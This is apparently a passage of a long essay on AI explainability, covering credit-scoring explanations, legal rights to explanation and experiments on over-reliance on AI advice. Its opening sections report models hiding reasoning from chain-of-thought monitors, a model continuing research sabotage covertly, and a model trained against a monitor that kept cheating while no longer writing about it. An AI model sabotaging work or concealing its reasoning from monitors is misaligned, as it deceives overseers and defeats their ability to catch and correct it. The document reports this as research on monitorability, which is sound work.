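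These results concern what Astra can do when asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the decline to greater control over reasoning on simpler tasks and to the ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. It adds that Astra still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. One commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, considers OpenAI's claim that Astra cannot hide such reasoning inside ordinary text unjustified. The objection is reasonable, because OpenAI's evidence is that its tests found no hidden reasoning, and such tests would miss reasoning that was hidden well. Still, Astra's failures on complex tasks are consistent with the argument that long reasoning has to go through the text.

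Anthropic has seen a similar change. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This is one reason the interpretability team now gives more weight to white-box monitoring.

*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, took over tasks where small acts of research sabotage had already begun. One version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its outputs were much more likely than the other models' to disagree with its chain of thought, which suggests that it was acting covertly. Researchers could not have detected this mismatch without readable reasoning.

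### Keeping reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile and ask developers to protect it. They recommend that developers measure how well this reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them in decisions about training and release. They also warn against designs in which a model reasons through internal numbers without converting them into words. Such designs might make models cheaper to run, so a developer that avoids them could end up with a slower or less capable model.

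Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing by trying to improve it. Baker and colleagues (2025) describe an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model during training whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. Many researchers therefore advise developers not to reward or penalise a model for the content of its reasoning, even when that content is alarming.

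That restraint may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not know why, but this control increased as Astra got better at solving problems without writing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, but concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. OpenAI says it will not let monitorability decline further beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

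A company that uses an agent could refuse any deletion for which the agent gives little or no reasoning. But if it orders the agent to write more, the agent may write a justification just to comply, and the employee would still need the server's own records.

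## What counts as an adequate explanation?

An agent may explain every deletion before making it, but whether the explanation helps depends on who reads it. For example, the agent might write, "Nobody has opened this database for ninety days." An employee who knows that the accounts department works on a yearly cycle can tell from this that the database may still be needed. The same explanation doesn't help a lawyer who has to establish which company is liable for the loss.

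*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) asks whether explainable AI research as a whole produces explanations that are useful to people affected by black-box decisions, and whether those people can use them to discuss and contest the decisions.

### Four purposes

The man who wants a car loan might want an explanation for several purposes. Suppose the bank uses the readable points model, which subtracts 25 points for a missed payment and 24 for his debts, leaving him with 571 when he needs 600.

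A loan applicant needs to see the data the bank used in order to correct an error in it. If their credit report lists an on-time payment as missed, they can spot the mistake without knowing anything about the model.

To contest the decision, the applicant also needs the bank's reasons. He may accept that every entry is right but argue that the bank should not count a debt that his employer is paying off. If he suspects discrimination, even a complete account of his own score may not be enough, because he has to compare it with how the model scores other people.

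A loan applicant who wants to know who is responsible for a decision needs to know who chose the model, who tested it, who set the threshold and whether a loan officer looked at his file. The points in his score hardly matter for this purpose.

To predict what will happen if he applies again, he needs to know how his score would change. Once the missed payment drops off his report, he will have 596 points, and the software will refuse him again unless he has also reduced his debts enough that they take no more than 20 points off his score. A letter giving "missed payment" and "level of debt" as the reasons would be true and would help him check his data, but he could not work this out from the letter.

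### The algorithm, the code and the run

An explanation can also describe the wrong level of a system. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that a person might know about a program:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn an input into an output. For the loan, these are the points table and the threshold.
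- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. The bank's code might treat a blank field as a zero, although the points table does not mention blanks.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. On the day the man applied, the software might have loaded another customer's credit report.

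Creel's examples come mostly from science. Cosmologists who ran the same model in two standard software packages found coding errors that their field had not noticed. The algorithm was sound, but the code did not implement it correctly. In telescopes on high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in memory and corrupt the data, an error that nobody could find by reading the code.

Each kind of transparency can exist without the others. An engineer with a small neural network and one applicant's data can trace every multiplication that led to the score and still be unable to state the general rule the network follows. Understanding one path through a program may also reveal little about the rest, since the easiest path to follow might be one that leads straight to an error message.

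Creel concludes that removing opacity completely takes all three kinds of transparency, but that one can be enough for a particular goal. An applicant needs run transparency to find a mistake in his file and functional transparency to plan his next application. The auditor of the agent's permission check mainly needs structural transparency, to find out whether the code contains a way around a rule such as "no deletion without approval." After a loss, investigators need the logs of the run that caused it, which record whether anyone approved the deletion and which version of the check was running.

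None of the three covers responsibility. To find out who decided to give administrator rights to the agent, investigators have to look at emails and meeting notes.

### Why this and not that?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) draw on earlier research to describe everyday explanations as contrastive and selective. Explanations are contrastive because people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, and selective because people expect to hear only the significant causes.

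An adequate explanation depends on the alternative the person asking has in mind. If the man asks why the bank refused him instead of approving him, the answer is that his missed payment and his debts together lowered his score too much. If he asks why his brother got a loan with the same debts, the answer may be that the brother has never missed a payment and has a slightly longer credit history. If he asks why the bank did not offer him a smaller loan, the reason may be the bank's lending policy, not the model.

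Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, discusses an opaque system that ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. The patient and her doctor need to know why this is more likely to have good results than the alternatives. Knowing that the system is very accurate does not help her weigh the operation against what she would lose by it. Holm accepts that accuracy alone may sometimes justify a doctor in following a system's output. They need an explanation here because doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, and her values are part of the decision.

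Holm adds that the right amount of detail depends on the audience's purpose. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, similarly treat opacity as relative to what a person is trying to do. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it was developed on and to help clinicians make good decisions with it.

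On this pragmatic view, an explanation can be adequate even if it simplifies. Holm compares explanations of opaque models with the ideal gas law, which does not describe real gases exactly but still helps people understand them. The comparison suggests a test for a refusal letter. The bank can rerun its model with the changes an applicant would make after reading the letter, and check whether the result matches what the letter led him to expect. A letter that mentioned only the missed payment would fail, because the applicant would still be four points short without it on his record.

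A weakness of the pragmatic view is that people can only ask about what they suspect. An applicant who doesn't know that his postal district affects his score will not ask about it. The bank decides which causes are significant enough to mention, and it has little incentive to mention this one. The applicant's questions therefore can't be the only standard. A regulator looking for discrimination needs a different explanation of the same model, whether or not any applicant has asked for one.

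### Causes and justifying reasons

Müller (2025) points out in *Deep opacity in AI* that someone who asks why their credit card application failed wants to know both what caused the refusal and what justifies it, meaning a reason that would make it acceptable.

The cause of a decision can differ from its justification. Lim and colleagues give the example of someone who reports a coworker for stealing office supplies, but does so out of dislike. The theft justifies the report, while the dislike explains it. A bank might truthfully tell the applicant that the model marked him down because of his district, which explains the refusal without justifying it. Or it might defend the refusal by pointing to his debts, even though the model ignored them. For someone who wants to contest a refusal, a reason is adequate only if it contributed to the score and the bank is entitled to use it.

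Müller also distinguishes three depths of opacity. It is shallow if the bank could give its reasons but does not, and standard if the bank's own analysts do not know them. It is deep if the analysts cannot possibly know what the system might do.

Deep opacity, in Müller's account, comes from the data. Nobody can know everything a set of data will reveal before analysing it and combining it with others. If the applicant lets the bank read two years of his account statements, some future method might infer an illness from his pharmacy payments. He therefore can't give fully informed consent, and the bank can't promise that his data contain no such information. Müller concludes that people who handle large amounts of data often cannot make the judgements that protecting privacy requires.

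This is a convincing argument against promises about everything a bank might one day learn from someone's data. It does not rule out explaining a refusal the bank has already made, because the bank used particular data in a particular model to make it. The better response to deep opacity is to collect less data, and Müller favours collecting only what is necessary.

### Krishnan's case against demanding interpretability

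Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the demand for interpretable models is partly misguided. One of Krishnan's objections is that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical method makes an algorithm interpretable.

Another objection is that people usually want interpretability in order to do something else, such as justify decisions or avoid discrimination, and there may be other ways to do it. Researchers who define the problem as a lack of interpretability rule out those alternatives from the start.

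Krishnan also thinks that tracing causes is a poor way to justify an output. A summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), quotes a comparison with a person who, asked about an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

Krishnan's argument works well in the deletion case. The company wants to keep its records, and it could do so by moving "deleted" databases to storage the agent cannot reach, without having to explain anything the agent did.

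It works less well for the credit score. The bank can look for discrimination without inspecting the model, by comparing refusal rates for younger and older applicants who are otherwise alike. But these statistics don't help an applicant who thinks the bank has misjudged him, because a model can treat both age groups equally on average and still get his case wrong. Contesting a decision involves arguing against the reasons for it, which he can't do unless he is told what they are, and the bank has nothing to offer in their place.

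### Do we hold machines to a double standard?

Human decisions are opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks a well-dressed, well-groomed young person is more likely to get a loan from a human credit checker than someone unshaven and dishevelled. The checker would probably not give appearance as a reason. People often misunderstand their own motives and make up plausible reasons afterwards, yet society accepts a few sentences from them as an explanation.

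Zerilli and colleagues contrast this with a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee. The committee found it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues argue that human decision-makers do not meet this standard, and that demanding it of AI could keep better tools out of the fields that need them most.

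Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but want it to cover a particular kind, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett describes three ways of explaining what something does, which refer to its physical make-up, its design, or its beliefs and desires (the "intentional stance"). If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that is a good explanation, and an account of her brain cells would not improve it. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to be more like the one about Mary's savings.

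Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.

Hill rejects the second premise. The hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same from one person to the next and change slowly. AI systems are trained on very different data for different goals, and they change quickly. Human prejudice is harmful but fairly predictable, so investigators know what to look for, while an opaque model may discriminate in a way nobody has thought of. If it also produces plausible reasons, they may hide the problem. A model can also affect more people, since a bank may use the same one for every applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only those who come to one desk.

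Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some cases call for an explanation of the system's design. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max on Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. An automatic system that controlled the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, one could say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. But to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that a single faulty sensor could cause the system to push the nose down, and that description leaves this out.

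Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than a brain, and are therefore more responsible for how the algorithm works. They conclude that a higher standard for algorithms is the right default, though other considerations may sometimes outweigh it.

The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. For an employee who has to approve one deletion, "the agent concluded that nobody uses this database" may be enough to prompt a call to the accounts department. An engineer who has to prevent the next mistake needs to know that the agent treats ninety days without use as proof of abandonment. A loan applicant does not need the model's weights, but he does need the real reasons for his score. Loan officers sometimes invent their reasons, but that does not justify letting software give false ones.

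### The comparison with experts

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks Zerilli and colleagues are wrong to compare AI with ordinary people. Ordinary people can usually explain their decisions in terms that most others understand, but specialists often cannot. A patient, for example, would need years of training to follow a doctor's reasoning completely. Patients still act reasonably when they follow medical advice, because licensing boards and similar institutions check that doctors are competent. On this view, transparency is often a proxy for trustworthiness, and institutions could find other ways to establish that opaque AI is trustworthy.

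Ross does not think this justifies every opaque system. Adapting the philosopher John Hardwig's account of when to defer to experts, Ross proposes three conditions for using opaque AI where it could seriously affect people's welfare:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale required.
- Transparent models are not practically able to do it.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available.

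Ross expects these conditions to rule out many systems already in use. Credit scoring is a likely example. Lenders used points tables for many loans long before they had neural networks, and readable models did as well as black boxes on the loan data in FICO's 2018 contest, so a bank with similar data would fail the second condition. The final check on deletions would also fail, because a short program can confirm that a database has a backup and that its owner has agreed. Ross's defence of opaque AI therefore offers little support for using it in either case. Forecasting extreme weather might pass all three conditions.

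### Reasons that an expert can argue with

Lim and colleagues also argue for transparency because it helps the professional who receives the advice. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while an AI model recommends another. If the model is transparent, the doctor can see that it gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, look into this and learn of a genetic risk she had overlooked. She then changes her mind for a reason she understands. In another case, she might find that the model had made a mistake and overrule it.

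A doctor who disagrees with an opaque model that has an excellent record can follow her own judgement, knowing that the model is right more often than she is, or follow the model without knowing where she went wrong. Even if following the model leads to the better treatment, she learns nothing she could use with the next patient.

Lim and colleagues call this process of weighing a model's reasons "critical engagement". They present it as one reason to prefer transparent models, though greater accuracy could outweigh it, and they limit the argument to medicine. The argument also depends on the quality of the explanation. They count an explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works.

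They also consider whether a second AI could supply good arguments for whatever the first one recommends. They compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions. The rhetorician can make a convincing case even for a wrong decision, so hearing the case gives the patient little reason to believe it.

The argument seems to apply beyond medicine, at least where someone with relevant knowledge has to approve a decision. A loan officer who sees that the model penalised an "unstable income" can check whether the applicant merely changed banks, but a 99% confidence score alone gives the officer nothing to check. The argument gives less support for explaining a model to someone who has no knowledge to add or no power to change the outcome.

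### What a bank in the European Union owes the applicant

Legislators and courts have had to decide what counts as adequate, and what the bank owes the applicant depends on where he lives.

In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When a lender automates the decision to enter into a contract, Article 22 also lets the applicant request human intervention, express their own view and contest the decision.

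A lender may buy credit scores from another company. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2023 SCHUFA case that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court of Justice turned to the content of the explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and an Austrian court found that this was not enough.

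A court in Vienna then appointed an expert to help work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

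According to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible enough. It may be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation, an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

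A company can't withhold information about a decision just by claiming that it is a trade secret. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that, as a rule, deny access whenever it would expose a trade secret.

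The word "actually" excludes plausible reasons that played no part in the score, which is a higher standard than people often meet when they explain their own decisions. A bank with a points table could meet it with a short letter. The letter would tell the man that the bank used his credit history, his missed payment and his debts, that he scored 571 against a threshold of 600, and what he would have needed to pass. He could use it to check his data, contest the decision and plan his next application. A bank with an opaque model would find this harder, since it might only be able to approximate the reasons for the score.

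If a loan officer genuinely makes each decision, the GDPR right may not apply, because the decision does not rest solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

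Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including the rule that classifies them as high-risk, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, but the right it grants depends on that classification and is hard to enforce until the classification applies. The applicant would be unwise to rely on that right alone in December 2026.

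The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit gives a credit applicant a firmer basis for seeking an explanation. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, express his view and request a review. Member states were to apply the directive's rules through their national laws from 20 November 2026.

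### What a bank in the United States owes him

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still require the bank to tell the applicant its specific principal reasons, or to tell him that he can ask for them. The bank doesn't have to explain how those reasons counted against him. If the bank relied on his credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. He can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

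| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the bank owes the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force | Which data it used and how, in plain language; human review on request |
| EU consumer credit directive | Applies from 20 November 2026 through national law | A clear explanation of the assessment and its logic; a review on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Doubtful for credit scoring | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
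| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | In force | The specific principal reasons |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | In force | The name of the reporting agency; access to a free report and a way to dispute it |

The American rules help the man find a wrong entry in his file, but they don't entitle him to learn that he would still be four points short without the missed payment. The European rules come closer to giving him that right. Under either system, he would have trouble proving discrimination from the explanation he receives, because he would not see how the model scored anyone else.

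None of these rights would help the company that lost its database, because they belong to people who are the subject of a decision, and the agent's decision was about a file. The company has to arrange in advance to get an explanation. It can store the server's logs where the agent cannot alter them, and it can require the agent's supplier by contract to keep a record of each run and hand it over after an accident.

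## Do explanations help people rely on AI correctly?

A true explanation that meets every legal standard may not improve decisions. A loan officer who reads good reasons for a score may stop looking for errors in it, and an employee who reads a sensible explanation for deleting an unused database may approve the deletion sooner. Researchers have tested this by giving people AI advice with and without explanations and counting how often they follow it when they should.

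### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

Suppose an agent proposes deleting 100 databases. Nobody needs 80 of them, so those proposals are right, but the company still needs the other 20. The numbers in this table are invented:

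| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All proposals accepted | 72 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 4 = 76 |

With explanations, the employee accepts far more proposals but makes the same number of correct decisions. The company gets rid of eight more useless databases but also loses eight more that it needs, which leaves it worse off.

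In general, a person's accuracy with AI advice is

p × a + (1 − p) × r,

where p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice the person accepts, and r is the share of wrong advice that the person replaces with the correct answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call r the error recovery rate. For a yes-or-no question, rejecting wrong advice is enough. If there are five options, someone may reject the advice and still choose wrongly.

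Some experiments measure only whether people follow correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so anything that made people more compliant would have looked like better judgement.

What people say about explanations is a poor guide to how explanations affect their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses for a series of patients. AI suggestions with a simple explanation influenced them no more than suggestions without one, and how useful a doctor found the explanations was unrelated to whether they had changed that doctor's prescriptions. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial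 intelligence*, describe some people who report trusting a system but don't use it, and others who call AI untrustworthy but still follow its advice.

### A visible formula and an odd apartment

A points table shows a loan officer exactly how the bank's model reached a score, but the officer may still not notice when the score is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of transparency in four experiments with 3,800 people, none chosen for expertise.

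In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but its predictions were practically the same in every version, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the formula that used two facts about each apartment were best at guessing what price the model would give. However, on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than others followed the model that used eight facts and whose workings were hidden, even though following it would have made them more accurate.

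The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The result was the same when 750 new participants saw prices closer to the US median.

Two further experiments suggest that this happened because the formula took attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. When people made their own estimates before learning about the model, those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's errors than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

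Loan officers know more about loans than most of these participants knew about apartments, so the effect on them may be smaller. A readable credit model still lets applicants contest the reasons for its decisions. But a bank should not assume that its officers will catch the model's mistakes just because they can read it.

### Explanations that make wrong advice more acceptable

Many earlier studies found that people did better with AI advice that came with explanations than on their own. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the gap is that large, people improve simply by accepting more of the AI's advice.

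Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted.

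Explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This did not happen with book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes. Even highlights that a human expert had chosen brought no significant gain.

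The effect also appears among clinicians, not only among people doing short online tasks. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap showed which parts of the chest x-ray the model had used.

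The researchers also deliberately built biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points compared with using no AI. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which could have warned the clinicians that something was wrong. But accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw the heatmaps. Heatmaps may help somewhat, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

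To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to work out what the highlighted area means and recognise that a sound diagnosis would not depend on it. Loan officers would face the same difficulty with a chart showing that a model gave heavy weight to "months at current address". They would have to realise that the model might be using this as a stand-in for age.

### What the pooled studies show

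*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to these results.

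People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

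The results varied greatly between experiments, so an average effect near zero could include some explanations that help and others that do harm. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a newer meta-analysis, also found that explanations add little on average to AI advice alone, and that studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. One of the more rigorous medical studies, reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, had a similar result. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

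### Fluent explanations from language models

Most of the explanations in those experiments were highlighted words, heatmaps or lists of factors. Language models write their explanations in paragraphs, which usually give arguments for the answer but may not describe how the model reached it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard yes-or-no style questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two because half of the answers were right.

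| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Acceptance of right answers rose more, so overall accuracy still rose slightly. That trade-off is acceptable for a trivia question, but not for a deletion that nobody can undo. Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time.

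People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, a share of about half. More capable models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer such clues.

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. People were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

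Written reasoning can also persuade people when it is wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of thought, some with errors the researchers had inserted. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and people who reported more trust tended to find fewer errors. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighting parts of a chain of thought helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive.

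Making explanations more persuasive does not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw two kinds that the researchers designed to vary in persuasiveness. This comparison was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiments.

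### A transparency checklist for intelligence analysts

Organisations often use a checklist to decide whether a system is transparent enough. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested a checklist based on the standards that US intelligence agencies apply to human reporting. Its nine criteria include sourcing, uncertainty, logic and accuracy. Users rate a system from 1 to 4 on each, for a total between 9 and 36.

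The researchers built two versions of a tool that summarises documents and asked 23 intelligence analysts to each use one to find a terrorist threat in a set of news reports. They designed one version to score well on the checklist, for example by letting analysts open the original documents and see how topics were related. It received an average rating of 27.8, compared with 19.9 for the other version. But the analysts who used it did not write better reports. Their reports averaged 2.82 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for the other analysts, a difference that could easily be chance with so few participants.

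A larger test, in which 146 airport security officers compared photographs of faces with help from an AI, had a similar result. The version designed to score well displayed more information, including the AI's confidence. Officers rated it higher on all nine criteria and trusted it more according to one of two questionnaires. Those who used it took longer, and they were not significantly more accurate (77%, compared with 75% for the others).

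The checklist let people tell the more informative version from the less informative one. But the study did not compare a reliable system with an unreliable one, so it can't show whether the checklist would help people tell those apart. Salehi and colleagues leave open how the ratings relate to appropriate trust. If an organisation approved systems by their total score, a developer could raise the score by adding information to the screen. Any trust this produced would be unwarranted, because the system would be no more capable than before.

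### Why explanations mislead

One likely reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Everett and colleagues describe trust as something people infer from limited cues, which may have little to do with how well a system works. Some of Theta's users said an answer without an explanation felt incomplete or hard to trust. A long, fluent explanation may therefore make people more likely to accept an answer, even if they don't examine the argument.

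Another reason is that checking takes effort. Suppose one in 100 of the agent's proposals is wrong, a wrong deletion costs the company $50,000, and a careful check would catch every error. The check is then worth up to 0.01 × $50,000 = $500 to the company. But the employee who has to do the checking has 40 other requests waiting and may get none of that benefit, so it is natural to save time by reading the agent's paragraph and clicking "approve".

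Explanations can also overload people. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the formula with all eight facts were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Similarly, adding the agent's full chain of thought to an approval screen could distract people from the one line that matters, such as the date the accounts department last opened the database.

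### When explanations help

Explanations should help most when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 is right. If the AI offers 83 × 103 instead, the same check exposes the mistake. This kind of explanation helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones without needing to know how the AI found the numbers.

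This may be why Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with LSAT questions than with visual puzzles. They gave 80 people advice from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that 60% of it was right. With the model's explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the right answers and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy was

(0.6 × 0.892) + (0.4 × 0.475) ≈ 0.725.

People who saw only the answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw expert-written explanations scored 55.5%. A reader can compare an argument about a logic question with the question's text line by line, but a paragraph about a visual pattern is harder to match to the picture. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. People given the best explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

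An explanation can also help by giving people information they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive reviews, a task at which people do little better than chance on their own. Explanations did not help much with judging whether a review was positive, because the highlighted words added almost nothing that people could not see for themselves.

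Developers can also train a model to write explanations that lead to better decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked people to judge whether a text was written by a human or an AI. They were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone, 51.2% to 55.2% with other explanations, and 63.8% with explanations from a model trained using records of human decisions. But a company could use much the same training to make people approve more requests, so it matters which decisions the training rewards.

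### Designing the approval of a deletion

None of these experiments asked people to approve an agent's commands, so applying them to the deletion case takes some judgement. The most useful change may be to have someone else approve the deletion. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better at the task than the AI. An employee in the computing department may know less about the database than the agent does, while someone in accounts knows that the records are needed every year, so the request should go to whoever owns the data.

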